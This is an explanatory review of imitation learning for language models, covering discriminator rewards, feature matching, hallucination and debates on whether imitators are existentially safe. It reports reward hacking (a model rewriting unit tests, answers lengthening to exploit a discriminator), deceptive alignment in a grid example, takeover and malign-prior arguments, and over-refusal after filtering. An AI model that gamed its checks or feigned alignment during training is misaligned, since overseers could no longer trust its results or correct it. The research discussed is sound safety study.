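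| Qwen 3 4B | 76.6 / 90.4 / 91.6 | 53.9 / 55.6 / 57.1 | 67.4 / 68.9 / 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine cases. The gain is about 14 or 16 points in school maths but less than 2 points elsewhere.

Much of the useful signal comes from matching the demonstration's final answer. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy was 31% when the critic had to tell the two sources of text apart and 56% when matching answers counted as positive. If the demonstration's answer is correct, the critic effectively has an answer key. A designer could use that key directly as a verifier, which did better than R-AIRL in all nine cases.

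Rewarding every token left Qwen 2.5 with an accuracy of 38.4% in school maths, far below SFT. In training on the mixed subjects, the learned reward could rise without any lasting improvement in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the critic makes more mistakes when it scores every token, and that these make the reward noisier.

A reward for each step can still help find errors and choose between answers, though. The researchers put one error into correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in the reward from one token to the next. The drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the critic had trained on the same kinds of error, so it may be worse at finding natural ones. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers also improved accuracy in 26 of 27 tests, by up to 17 points.

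### Matching features of the text

A critic must be updated as the model changes. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes energy-based fine-tuning, which avoids this by using a fixed measure of similarity. A frozen copy of the original model processes each text, and the activations in three of its layers form a list of numbers, φ. Training aims to give the model's continuations the same average φ as the demonstrations. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, except that a network supplies the features.

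For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* continuations. In the basic version, continuation *y*<sub>j</sub> earns

$$r_j=2\,\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y^{D})-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y_k)$$

where *y*<sup>D</sup> is the demonstration. The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other continuations.

For example, suppose half the demonstrators greet a reader with "Hello" and half with "Good morning", and the two greetings have completely different features of length 1. If the model always writes "Hello", that greeting earns an average reward of 1 − 2 = −1. "Good morning" would earn 1 − 0 = 1, so training encourages the model to use both. Without the second term, the two greetings would earn the same reward, and the model could keep writing only "Hello".

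Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on code and translation. They measured code by the share of problems solved and translation by COMET, an automatic score for quality.

| Task | SFT | Energy-based | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from instructions, one attempt | 48.3% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Code from instructions, best of 16 | 72.8% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Training on raw code, one attempt | 50.4% | 54.8% | none used |
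| Translation (COMET) | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |

Energy-based fine-tuning beats SFT by 4 to 7 points on code and by very little on translation. On code, matching features did about as well as training with unit tests as the verifier. For translation, the verifier only measured overlap with a reference translation. Training with that verifier improved to 0.724 when a round of SFT came first, and energy-based fine-tuning reached 0.734 from the same start.

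Surprisingly, energy-based fine-tuning also predicted held-out demonstrations of writing code from instructions better than SFT, with a log loss of 0.21 per token compared with 0.29. Most runs also included some SFT loss, but the advantage remained without it. Training with unit tests produced better programs but raised the log loss to 0.77, making the model much worse at predicting the demonstrators' text.

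The features may matter less than their description suggests. Performance fell only modestly when a network with random weights replaced the frozen copy, and a larger pretrained network didn't help. Part of the benefit may come from training on the model's own continuations, regardless of what the network has learned about meaning. Those continuations were only eight tokens long during training, but the improvement carried over to longer ones. Like the other methods here, this one has been tested only on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and its authors leave longer practice runs for future work.

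## What do language models learn wrongly from written demonstrations?

Energy-based fine-tuning matches features from inside a neural network, so people can't read them to see what the reward favours. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight named features instead. One of them, answer length, proved easy to exploit.

PARED describes each answer with eight features. A second language model scores two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1 to 10. The other six are the answer's length and the share of it devoted to each of five topics. A discriminator learns weights for these features, their squares and their products to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is log *D*, where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration.

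GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. Each one answers a prompt from a public dataset, and half are for adults and half for children. Most of the experiments train Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with a separate discriminator for each audience.

### Ever longer answers

Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained it on the PARED reward. In one run they fitted the discriminator once and froze it, and in another they kept refitting it to the model's recent answers. They repeated both runs without the length feature. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, and the win rates exclude ties.

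| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the end of training | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Discriminator's AUC at the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the model's answers averaged 574 at the start of the frozen run. The AUC is the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random answer from the model. At 0.5, the discriminator can't tell the two apart. At 0.076, it rates the model's answer as more expert than the demonstration 92% of the time. Fine-tuning alone had a win rate of 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward undid much of the earlier progress.

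The weights show how this happened. In the discriminator for adults, length adds

$$2.57\,\ell+2.75\,\ell^2$$

to the log-odds that an answer is a demonstration, where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises this from 0.9 to 3.3, which multiplies the odds by about ten. (Length also appears in products with the other features, which this leaves out.) The discriminator learned these weights before the model wrote such long answers, and nothing corrected them afterwards.

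Why the discriminator favoured length is less clear, since the fine-tuned model's answers were already slightly longer than the demonstrations. In the refitted run, the discriminator barely separated the two at the start (AUC 0.52), so its weights may have reflected small or accidental differences, which training then magnified. When training began from the original model instead, the AUC started at 0.83 and answers didn't grow in this way, even with a frozen discriminator.

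Removing length from the features worked about as well as refitting. The rows with and without length come from separate rounds of judging, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 25 points. A designer has to know which feature to remove, and readable weights help identify it.

A discriminator can also favour longer answers even when nobody has listed length as a feature. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate GPT-5's answers using a discriminator that reads the whole text. When they froze the discriminator, the model's answers grew to up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps. They saw no such growth over thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator. But they chose which saved copy of each model to evaluate partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so some drift in length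 may remain.

If the discriminator is refit only to the latest answers, the model is again training against a discriminator that keeps changing. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons. With this change, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times, but average win rates rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

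PARED's gains in quality are also weaker evidence for imitation than they seem. After fine-tuning, the refitted reward raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, but the answers moved further from the demonstrations. Their distance on the eight features taken together, measured by squared MMD, rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Learning from demonstrations also doesn't always beat rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness directly. After fine-tuning, the direct reward did worse than PARED on Qwen (73.8% against 85.8%) but better on another small model, Gemma 3 4B (75.9% against 61.8%).

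### Small edits that don't fix the bug

A discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrations, and correctness may not be the easiest difference to detect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found this in *Right in the Right Way* when they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to repair programs. Their data from programming contests included 22,000 buggy programs with human-written fixes.

Training a model on unit tests alone made it much better at fixing bugs, but it also learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. A method called VARL rewards only answers that pass the tests, and gives more reward to those that look more human to a discriminator. Training with VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as training on tests alone, while keeping edits about as small as people's.

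In the most informative run, which used the discriminator without the tests, the model still made small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy did not improve. Supervised fine-tuning gave much the same result.

Suppose a loop runs one step too far because the programmer wrote "<=" instead of "<". Changing that symbol fixes the bug, while changing a "+1" to "+2" on another line is an equally small edit that doesn't fix it. A discriminator can measure the size of an edit directly, but it would have to trace what the program does to determine whether the edit works.

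A discriminator can sometimes teach correctness, as RARO's critic did in maths, but that critic writes out its reasoning and is given both the expert's answer and the model's. VARL's discriminator is given one program and outputs only a probability, which probably makes errors harder to detect.

Chi and colleagues found another sign that a model can resemble its demonstrator more closely yet give worse answers. They compared two versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, one fine-tuned on GPT-5's answers and one trained with their discriminator. The fine-tuned version shared more short runs of words with GPT-5, but GPT-4o gave its answers a lower average score (50.6 against 52.1).

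### Why VARL multiplies

VARL's reward is

$$r=v\times D$$

where *v* is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. Damani and colleagues chose a product so that correctness comes first. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks, and nobody has to choose a weight for each part.

The score also has to be positive. If VARL used PARED's log *D*, which is always negative, a correct answer would earn less than a wrong one.

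The product matters most when the verifier has a flaw. In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target number. It submits two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks the solution. It is supposed to leave the test alone, but it can also pass by rewriting the test.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. If the model being trained currently cheats 80% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives honest answers a *D* of about 0.8 and cheating answers about 0.1.

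| Answer | *v* | *D* | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cheating | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If one honest attempt in five succeeds, honest attempts get an average reward of 1.0 under the sum and 0.16 under the product. Cheating gets 1.1 under the sum and 0.1 under the product, so the sum encourages the model to cheat, while the product encourages it to solve the problem.

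In the experiment, training on the flawed verifier alone led the model to stop doing the arithmetic and edit the test instead. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to what training on an incorruptible test achieved, and the model cheated on only about 1% of answers. Adding the two rewards worked much less well on this task, but made little difference in bug fixing. A common alternative is to penalize the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. The model still cheated on more than 96% of answers at every penalty strength tested.

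VARL's discriminator penalizes cheating by editing tests only because it is more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations. During training, cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the same reward would have favoured it.

### Ominous stories and repeated chords

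Damani and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to write stories, using human stories from Reddit as demonstrations. Unit tests can't check stories, so a language model served as the verifier by choosing between the generated story and a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training.

Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method. VARL stayed much closer to the human mix.

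Length was a problem here too, because the discriminator relied heavily on it when given whole stories, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. Like PARED's designers, they had to decide in advance which kinds of similarity should count.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator to address a similar problem in music. The model plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which note comes next. Reinforcement learning rewarded chords that fit the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few safe ones. The researchers then added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in existing songs.

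In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the chords fit worse, and the result held across three training runs. The model trained only to predict chords from songs has the same weakness as the small edits that fixed nothing. Its chords are as varied as real ones but often don't fit what the other musician is playing.

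Wu and colleagues add their rewards instead of multiplying them, and the relative weights affect the results. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456, as expected, since the discriminator sees only the chords and not the melody. The model still needed hand-written penalties for breaking basic rules. Without them, it exploited the reward in a new way, by producing sequences that weren't valid chords.

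Twelve experienced musicians played with the system and with an earlier one that had no discriminator. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". On average, the musicians rated the new system higher for how quickly it adapted and how much control they had. But the earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, so the higher ratings may not be due to the discriminator alone.

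### Facts the model doesn't know

A demonstration can also do harm when everything in it is true, if the demonstrator knows more than the model. Suppose the demonstrator writes an accurate biography of a little-known chemist the model has never learned about. Training still rewards the model for producing a confident list of dates and places. The model could learn those facts, or learn to write confident biographies whether or not it knows the facts.

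According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts more slowly than examples that agree with what they have already learned. After learning the new facts, the models may make more mistakes about old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it never got right, then tested it on other questions it could answer before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When training included only facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

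Training a language model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it learned earlier. One explanation is that the model learns to answer questions whether or not it has learned the answers. Another is that the new facts interfere with the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some had names like "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes for names. Both kinds train the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so the first explanation predicts the same loss of accuracy from both. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones and by at most 4 when they were codes.

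Their explanation treats the model as a memory that stores each answer under an internal representation of the place, *k*. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by approximately

$$\eta\,c\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\ k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *c* depends on the answers. The last factor measures how similar the two representations are. A random code has little in common with "Milan", so learning it does little damage. Names that mixed real pieces with code did an intermediate amount of damage, as this account predicts.

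The damage is avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, the model learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. The damage was also smaller with ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 below its starting level.

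However, Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. Their experiment is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't test whether a model learns to make up answers to questions it could never answer.

### Learning when to stop

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that. They split each demonstration into separate claims and ask the untrained model five questions about each, sampling two answers per question. A claim counts as known if the answers support it for at least two questions and contradict it for no more than two. Another language model then rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

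In their most controlled experiment, they varied the share of factual claims in the demonstrations that were known, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. They then asked each fine-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The column of unsupported claims below is calculated from the number and share of supported ones.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
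|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known claims in the training data from half to all removed about 60% of the unsupported claims, but also 37% of the supported ones. Much of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. The model trained only on known claims also made fewer unsupported claims per biography it wrote, about 9 instead of 13, but it may have been writing about better-known people.

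All three training sets contained 302 examples of refusing, yet two of the models almost never refused to write a biography. Examples of refusing seem to have little effect if the other demonstrations still train the model to make claims it can't support. This supports the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows, although Kaplan and colleagues' experiment was evidence against that idea. The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Interference can explain why a model loses facts it had, and the confidence it copies from demonstrations can explain why it guesses at facts it never had.

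The evidence is limited because the training sets differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer, and this experiment used one small model and one set of demonstrations. Filtering also made the model too cautious. In a separate test of instruction-following, a model trained on filtered demonstrations refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

In Becker and colleagues' comparison, having the model write its own demonstrations to keep them within its knowledge didn't reduce unsupported claims, since the model's own answers already contain made-up claims.

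### Errors that people share

A model that repeats a superstition has a different problem, because it has learned a claim that is false. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin and colleagues, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) recounts that in the original results, the best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attributed this to imitation, since a model that predicts human text well also predicts common human mistakes.

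Newer results are harder to interpret. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives five models accuracy scores between 0.59 and 0.67 on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3's overall score was 0.74 on logical falsehoods but 0.30 on misinformation. These scores combine several measures, so they aren't comparable with the 58%. The models, which include Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence about how often today's best models repeat such errors.

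Removing unknown facts from the demonstrations does little about shared errors. In Becker and colleagues' tests, it raised the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA only from 54.4 to 55.5. That makes sense, because their filter checks whether the model recalls a claim consistently, not whether the claim is true. A model trained on thousands of mentions of the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck will recall it consistently, so the filter would count it as known.

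## Would an excellent imitator of people be safe?

Some AI researchers fear that systems far more capable than today's could take control of the world and cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that only imitates people would very probably not do this, however advanced it was.

They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept everyone's death. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who expects this training to lead to extinction needs a careful argument for every step.

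The claim covers only systems that learn by predicting what people do, and only extinction, not lesser harms such as fraud. It depends mostly on the premise that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. The other premise, that nobody has taken over the world, is weaker. Nobody has done so partly because nobody has been able to, so history is poor evidence of what people would do with the power.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. Most involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goal.

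### Copying a planner

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to predict their decisions by doing something like human planning. The model probably won't reproduce the process exactly, so it may plan towards goals that differ from the person's and seek power or resources as a means to them. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a certain distance ahead, and an AI learns to plan without that limit.

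Suppose the tea robot's demonstrator never thinks more than an hour ahead. A planner without that limit might carry tea in the same way, but also stockpile it in case of a shortage next year. If the limit takes ten extra bits to write down, the unlimited planner starts out about a thousand times more probable. Each time the demonstrator makes a decision to which the limited planner gave a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited one 0.1, the odds shift toward the limited planner by a factor of nine, so four such decisions put it ahead. Decisions to which both planners gave the same probability don't change the odds, however many there are.

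Cohen and Hutter think the recordings contain many decisions that rule out the dangerous planner. They read Krueger as saying that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and that the best way to achieve most things starts with taking control of humanity. They reply that people never do this, even when they work hard at a goal, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper. An imitator could use an optimal planner in a few special contexts and a human one everywhere else, but that would be a more complicated explanation of the data than human planning throughout.

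This reply is strong against a planner that would seize power at every opportunity. It is weaker against Krueger's own example, where the planner is nearly human and the missing limit may matter only in situations that nobody recorded.

A neural network also doesn't compare finished explanations in this way. It might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a system may first become good at pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal, and only later, if at all, pursue the goal itself. For part of training, the planner would then be competent but have the wrong aim.

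Krueger is unsure how much any of this matters. Small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless, and designers could restrict the model to kinds that can't plan. (Such a model would presumably be bad at imitating people who do plan.)

A commenter on Krueger's post argues that a discriminator would catch a dangerous imitator. A person might be able to seize an AI laboratory by force but doesn't, so even a fairly simple discriminator could recognise an attempt as something the person wouldn't do. To catch subtler methods, the discriminator might need access to the imitator's internal workings. Krueger replies that such an idealised discriminator probably won't exist in time. The discriminators that rewarded ever longer answers give that doubt some support.

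Another commenter points out that "imitate a human" is an imprecise instruction. The shortest program that reproduces a terabyte of human decisions might simulate the whole universe and read the records off the hard drive that holds them. It would then predict the next file on the drive, whether or not that file recorded a human decision.

Krueger warns more broadly that a system trained by supervised learning may act as if it wanted to influence the world, depending on what it learned to predict. Krueger does see some truth in the opposing view, that supervised learning is safe because it only improves predictions on the present example and has no built-in incentive to influence the world.

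### A plan that nobody carries out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the planner argument more briefly in a 2023 tweet. He said that if a system can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out how to reach a goal), then the ability to do that reasoning exists somewhere inside the system.

Cohen and Hutter accept that the imitator would have this ability but deny that it would use it for its own ends. A reasoning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. If an imitator simulates someone who plans to manufacture computers by sending emails, the plan is stored as numbers in memory and no email is sent. The routine would be dangerous only if it planned for some other goal, using actions the computer can actually take. Running it that way would not help the imitator predict people.

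An imitator with an email account carries out the plans of the person it imitates, so its safety depends on who that person is and how good the imitation is.

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to find out and which possible answers to consider. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to imitators. Some part of the system might direct its attention to predict people well, then conclude that it could predict them better by controlling them.

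They reply that this part would have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. It could explain everything it has observed with the simpler belief that its choices affect the computation and that its job ends when the prediction comes out. It may know a lot about the Earth and the computers on it, but to plan a takeover it would also need a model of how the outside world would change if it chose differently. A computation can occasionally disturb the outside world through a hardware fault, but a system with no reason to look for such a fault is unlikely to exploit one for the first time.

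This reply fits behaviour cloning, where the training examples are fixed recordings. It fits adversarial imitation less well, because the agent acts during training and observes the results.

### Behaving well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for the possibility that a system pursues the intended goal during training only in order to avoid being changed. In their example, an agent on a small grid has the goal of reaching corner B, but its designers want it to reach corner A. The agent has two runs in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B in training, the designers' algorithm changes its goal to A.

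| Strategy | Training runs | Later runs | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Pretend to want A | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

An agent that knows all this and cares about every run does better by pretending. Hubinger and colleagues say deception requires a goal that extends beyond the next change to the system, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of being changed will end.

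Cohen and Hutter object that this example involves reinforcement learning, and that the original paper claims only that deception *could* happen. They also doubt that an imitator would acquire the beliefs deception requires, because part of a network can help predict recorded behaviour without representing itself as something that will still exist after the next update.

That objection is weaker for language models, because people have written a great deal about how AI systems are trained, and a good imitator of human text will know this material. Cohen and Hutter could answer that a model can know how such systems work without treating its own outputs as actions within one. Even so, a model that has read about AI seems closer to treating them that way than a robot that has only watched people stack blocks.

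Their other objection is that a deceptive part is unlikely to survive training. To imitate well during training, the network must contain something that works out what a person would do. The deceptive part adds only its approval, and in Cohen and Hutter's words, "A rock could do that." Training adjusts parameters towards better prediction, so it should gradually put the deceptive part's parameters to better use. The deceptive part can't stop this by predicting badly, since training would then change it too.

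Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and it gets more complicated if the deceptive part of the network shares parameters with the part that imitates. They expect the shared parameters to specialise in imitation eventually, but training might end before that happens.

### Fictional villains and simulated beings

In Branwen's (2022) story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a system reads about "Clippy", an AI that turns against people to make paperclips. The system's own situation resembles Clippy's, so it assigns a probability of 0.001% to being Clippy. This shifts its behaviour slightly towards what Clippy would do. It then treats that behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. The probability rises to 0.1% and keeps climbing.

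Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator should assign little probability to being inside a story about a superintelligence, because humans on Earth produced its data. Someone could deliberately prompt it with such a story, but it would predict what a human author would write next, and a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work. Branwen's system also isn't a pure imitator, because it is trained partly by reinforcement learning, and the huge reward it would get as Clippy changes its decisions.

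The reply does not rule out smaller harms. Many people know how to break into a badly secured computer, so an imitator with internet access might actually do so while continuing a story about a hacker. Also, once an imitator has been acting for a while, it has written most of the recent text itself, so it is no longer true that a human produced that text.

The remaining argument comes from Christiano and concerns an ideal predictor called *Solomonoff induction*. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings might evolve. Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that such beings would have a reason to influence the predictions if anyone used them to make decisions. They could broadcast a stream of data that matched human behaviour for years,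 then insert a "mistake" at the right moment, such as instructions for building an AI that serves them.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick at random which world to copy. A program that picks from the same worlds directly, without the beings, should be simpler and would fit the data just as well. If the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives too.

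In the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Christiano argues that the beings could broadcast in many ways at once, while it is hard to single out a particular camera on Earth in a description of the universe. Cohen objects that the beings could never learn which part of their world the program outputs, so their guesses would be no better than chance, and the two leave the disagreement unresolved.

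*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection, that the beings would have to simulate a universe containing a predictor that simulates them, so they would fall further and further behind. A commenter replies that rough understanding may be enough, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress it without building a copy of it. But nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and according to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the malign prior argument only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will build.

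### How good does the imitation have to be?

An imitator can score well on average and still cause rare disasters. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand it does something terrible that the person would never do, and otherwise behaves exactly like the person. Its log loss would be only about 0.001 per run higher than a perfect imitator's, but a million runs would include about a thousand disasters.

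Taking over the world would require a long series of competent steps, however, and random errors are more likely to ruin such a plan than to produce one. The arguments about inner planners matter so much because a planner could make the errors all serve the same goal.

Recordings also don't cover situations that nobody has been in. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also limited with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator soon needs to ask much less often. But like DAgger, the method needs an available demonstrator, and it requires too much computation for any real computer to run exactly.

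Even a perfect imitator could be unsafe, because it would reproduce rare harmful behaviour. If one demonstrator in 100,000 would sabotage a power station when given the controls, a perfect imitator of the whole group would do so about ten times in a million runs. Very few people would accept human extinction, but an imitator of everyone would sometimes act like those few. Developers can choose their demonstrators carefully, but it is hard to screen people for behaviour they have never had the chance to show.

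Safety also depends on how many imitators run and how fast. One commenter on Krueger's post expects that an imitation of a human could be extremely fast without being qualitatively more intelligent. Ten thousand copies running at fifty times human speed would do 500,000 years of human work in a year. No individual has ever taken over the world, but that is weak evidence about a workforce that doesn't sleep and may not need anyone else's cooperation. The premise that hardly anyone wants extinction holds up better, because copying a person doesn't change what the person wants. But copying also reproduces errors, so all the copies would share any flaw in the imitator.

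### When reinforcement learning follows imitation

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't cover today's leading language models, which developers train first to predict human text and then with reinforcement learning. They think capable agents that plan over the long term are far riskier, because developers train these agents to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible.

Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the model's KL divergence from its imitative version. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that without a penalty, maximising the reward makes the model's output collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring texts. With the penalty, the imitative model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. A high enough reward can therefore make a very unlikely answer likely, unless the imitative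 model gives that answer zero probability.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitative model should assign some probability to almost everything. Their simplest result concerns the order of the two policies in the divergence. Suppose a person never takes some action, an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and an agent copies the imitator exactly.

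| Divergence | Value |
|---|---|
| Person from imitator (what imitation training reduces) | 0.005 |
| Agent from imitator (what the penalty limits) | 0 |
| Agent from person | infinite |

So an agent can stay close to a good imitator and still do things the person never would.

Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every program consistent with the person's past behaviour, as in Solomonoff induction. For each program that predicts the person well, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event *E* that has never happened before, and pursues high reward from then on. Since the two agree on all the data so far, no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The imitator has to take the reward-seeking program seriously, and the only thing that counts against it is its extra length. An agent that waits for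 *E* and then pursues near-maximal reward therefore pays a total penalty of roughly

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

at most. *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, *U* is the agent's objective and *d* is a small constant. The third term covers the return *v* that the agent aims for, multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The agent can adjust its target slightly to make this product a simple number. If everything adds up to 200 bits and the agent writes a million more tokens, the penalty averages 0.0002 bits per token.

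More demonstrations help very little. A simple event that has never happened becomes harder to find as demonstrations accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this slow growth to the experience with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

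The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy that incurs little penalty exists, but not that training will find it. The theorem also matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work. In an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, they found that the imitative model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that an agent trained with the penalty exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising strategies are simple in practice.

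This account fits Damani and colleagues' test-editing model, which kept cheating at every penalty strength they tried. If the fine-tuned model cheated in one answer out of ten, as its demonstrations did, a model that always cheated would diverge from it by only log 10, or about 2.3, per answer. The penalty therefore gives little protection against behaviour that the imitative model already shows.

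Measures other than KL divergence may be worse. A limit on the total variation distance would let the agent do anything with a small probability, even if the imitation were perfect. But the KL penalty can be too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports experiments in which the imitative policy's average action stayed the same while its spread shrank. As the spread shrank, the penalty grew sharply and training became unstable. How much the penalty restrains an agent therefore depends on how confident the imitator is, and that confidence is least justified in unfamiliar situations.

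Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the reference model. Because it can ask, it doesn't have to spread its probability over everything the person might conceivably do. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but they don't yet have a practical approximation to test.
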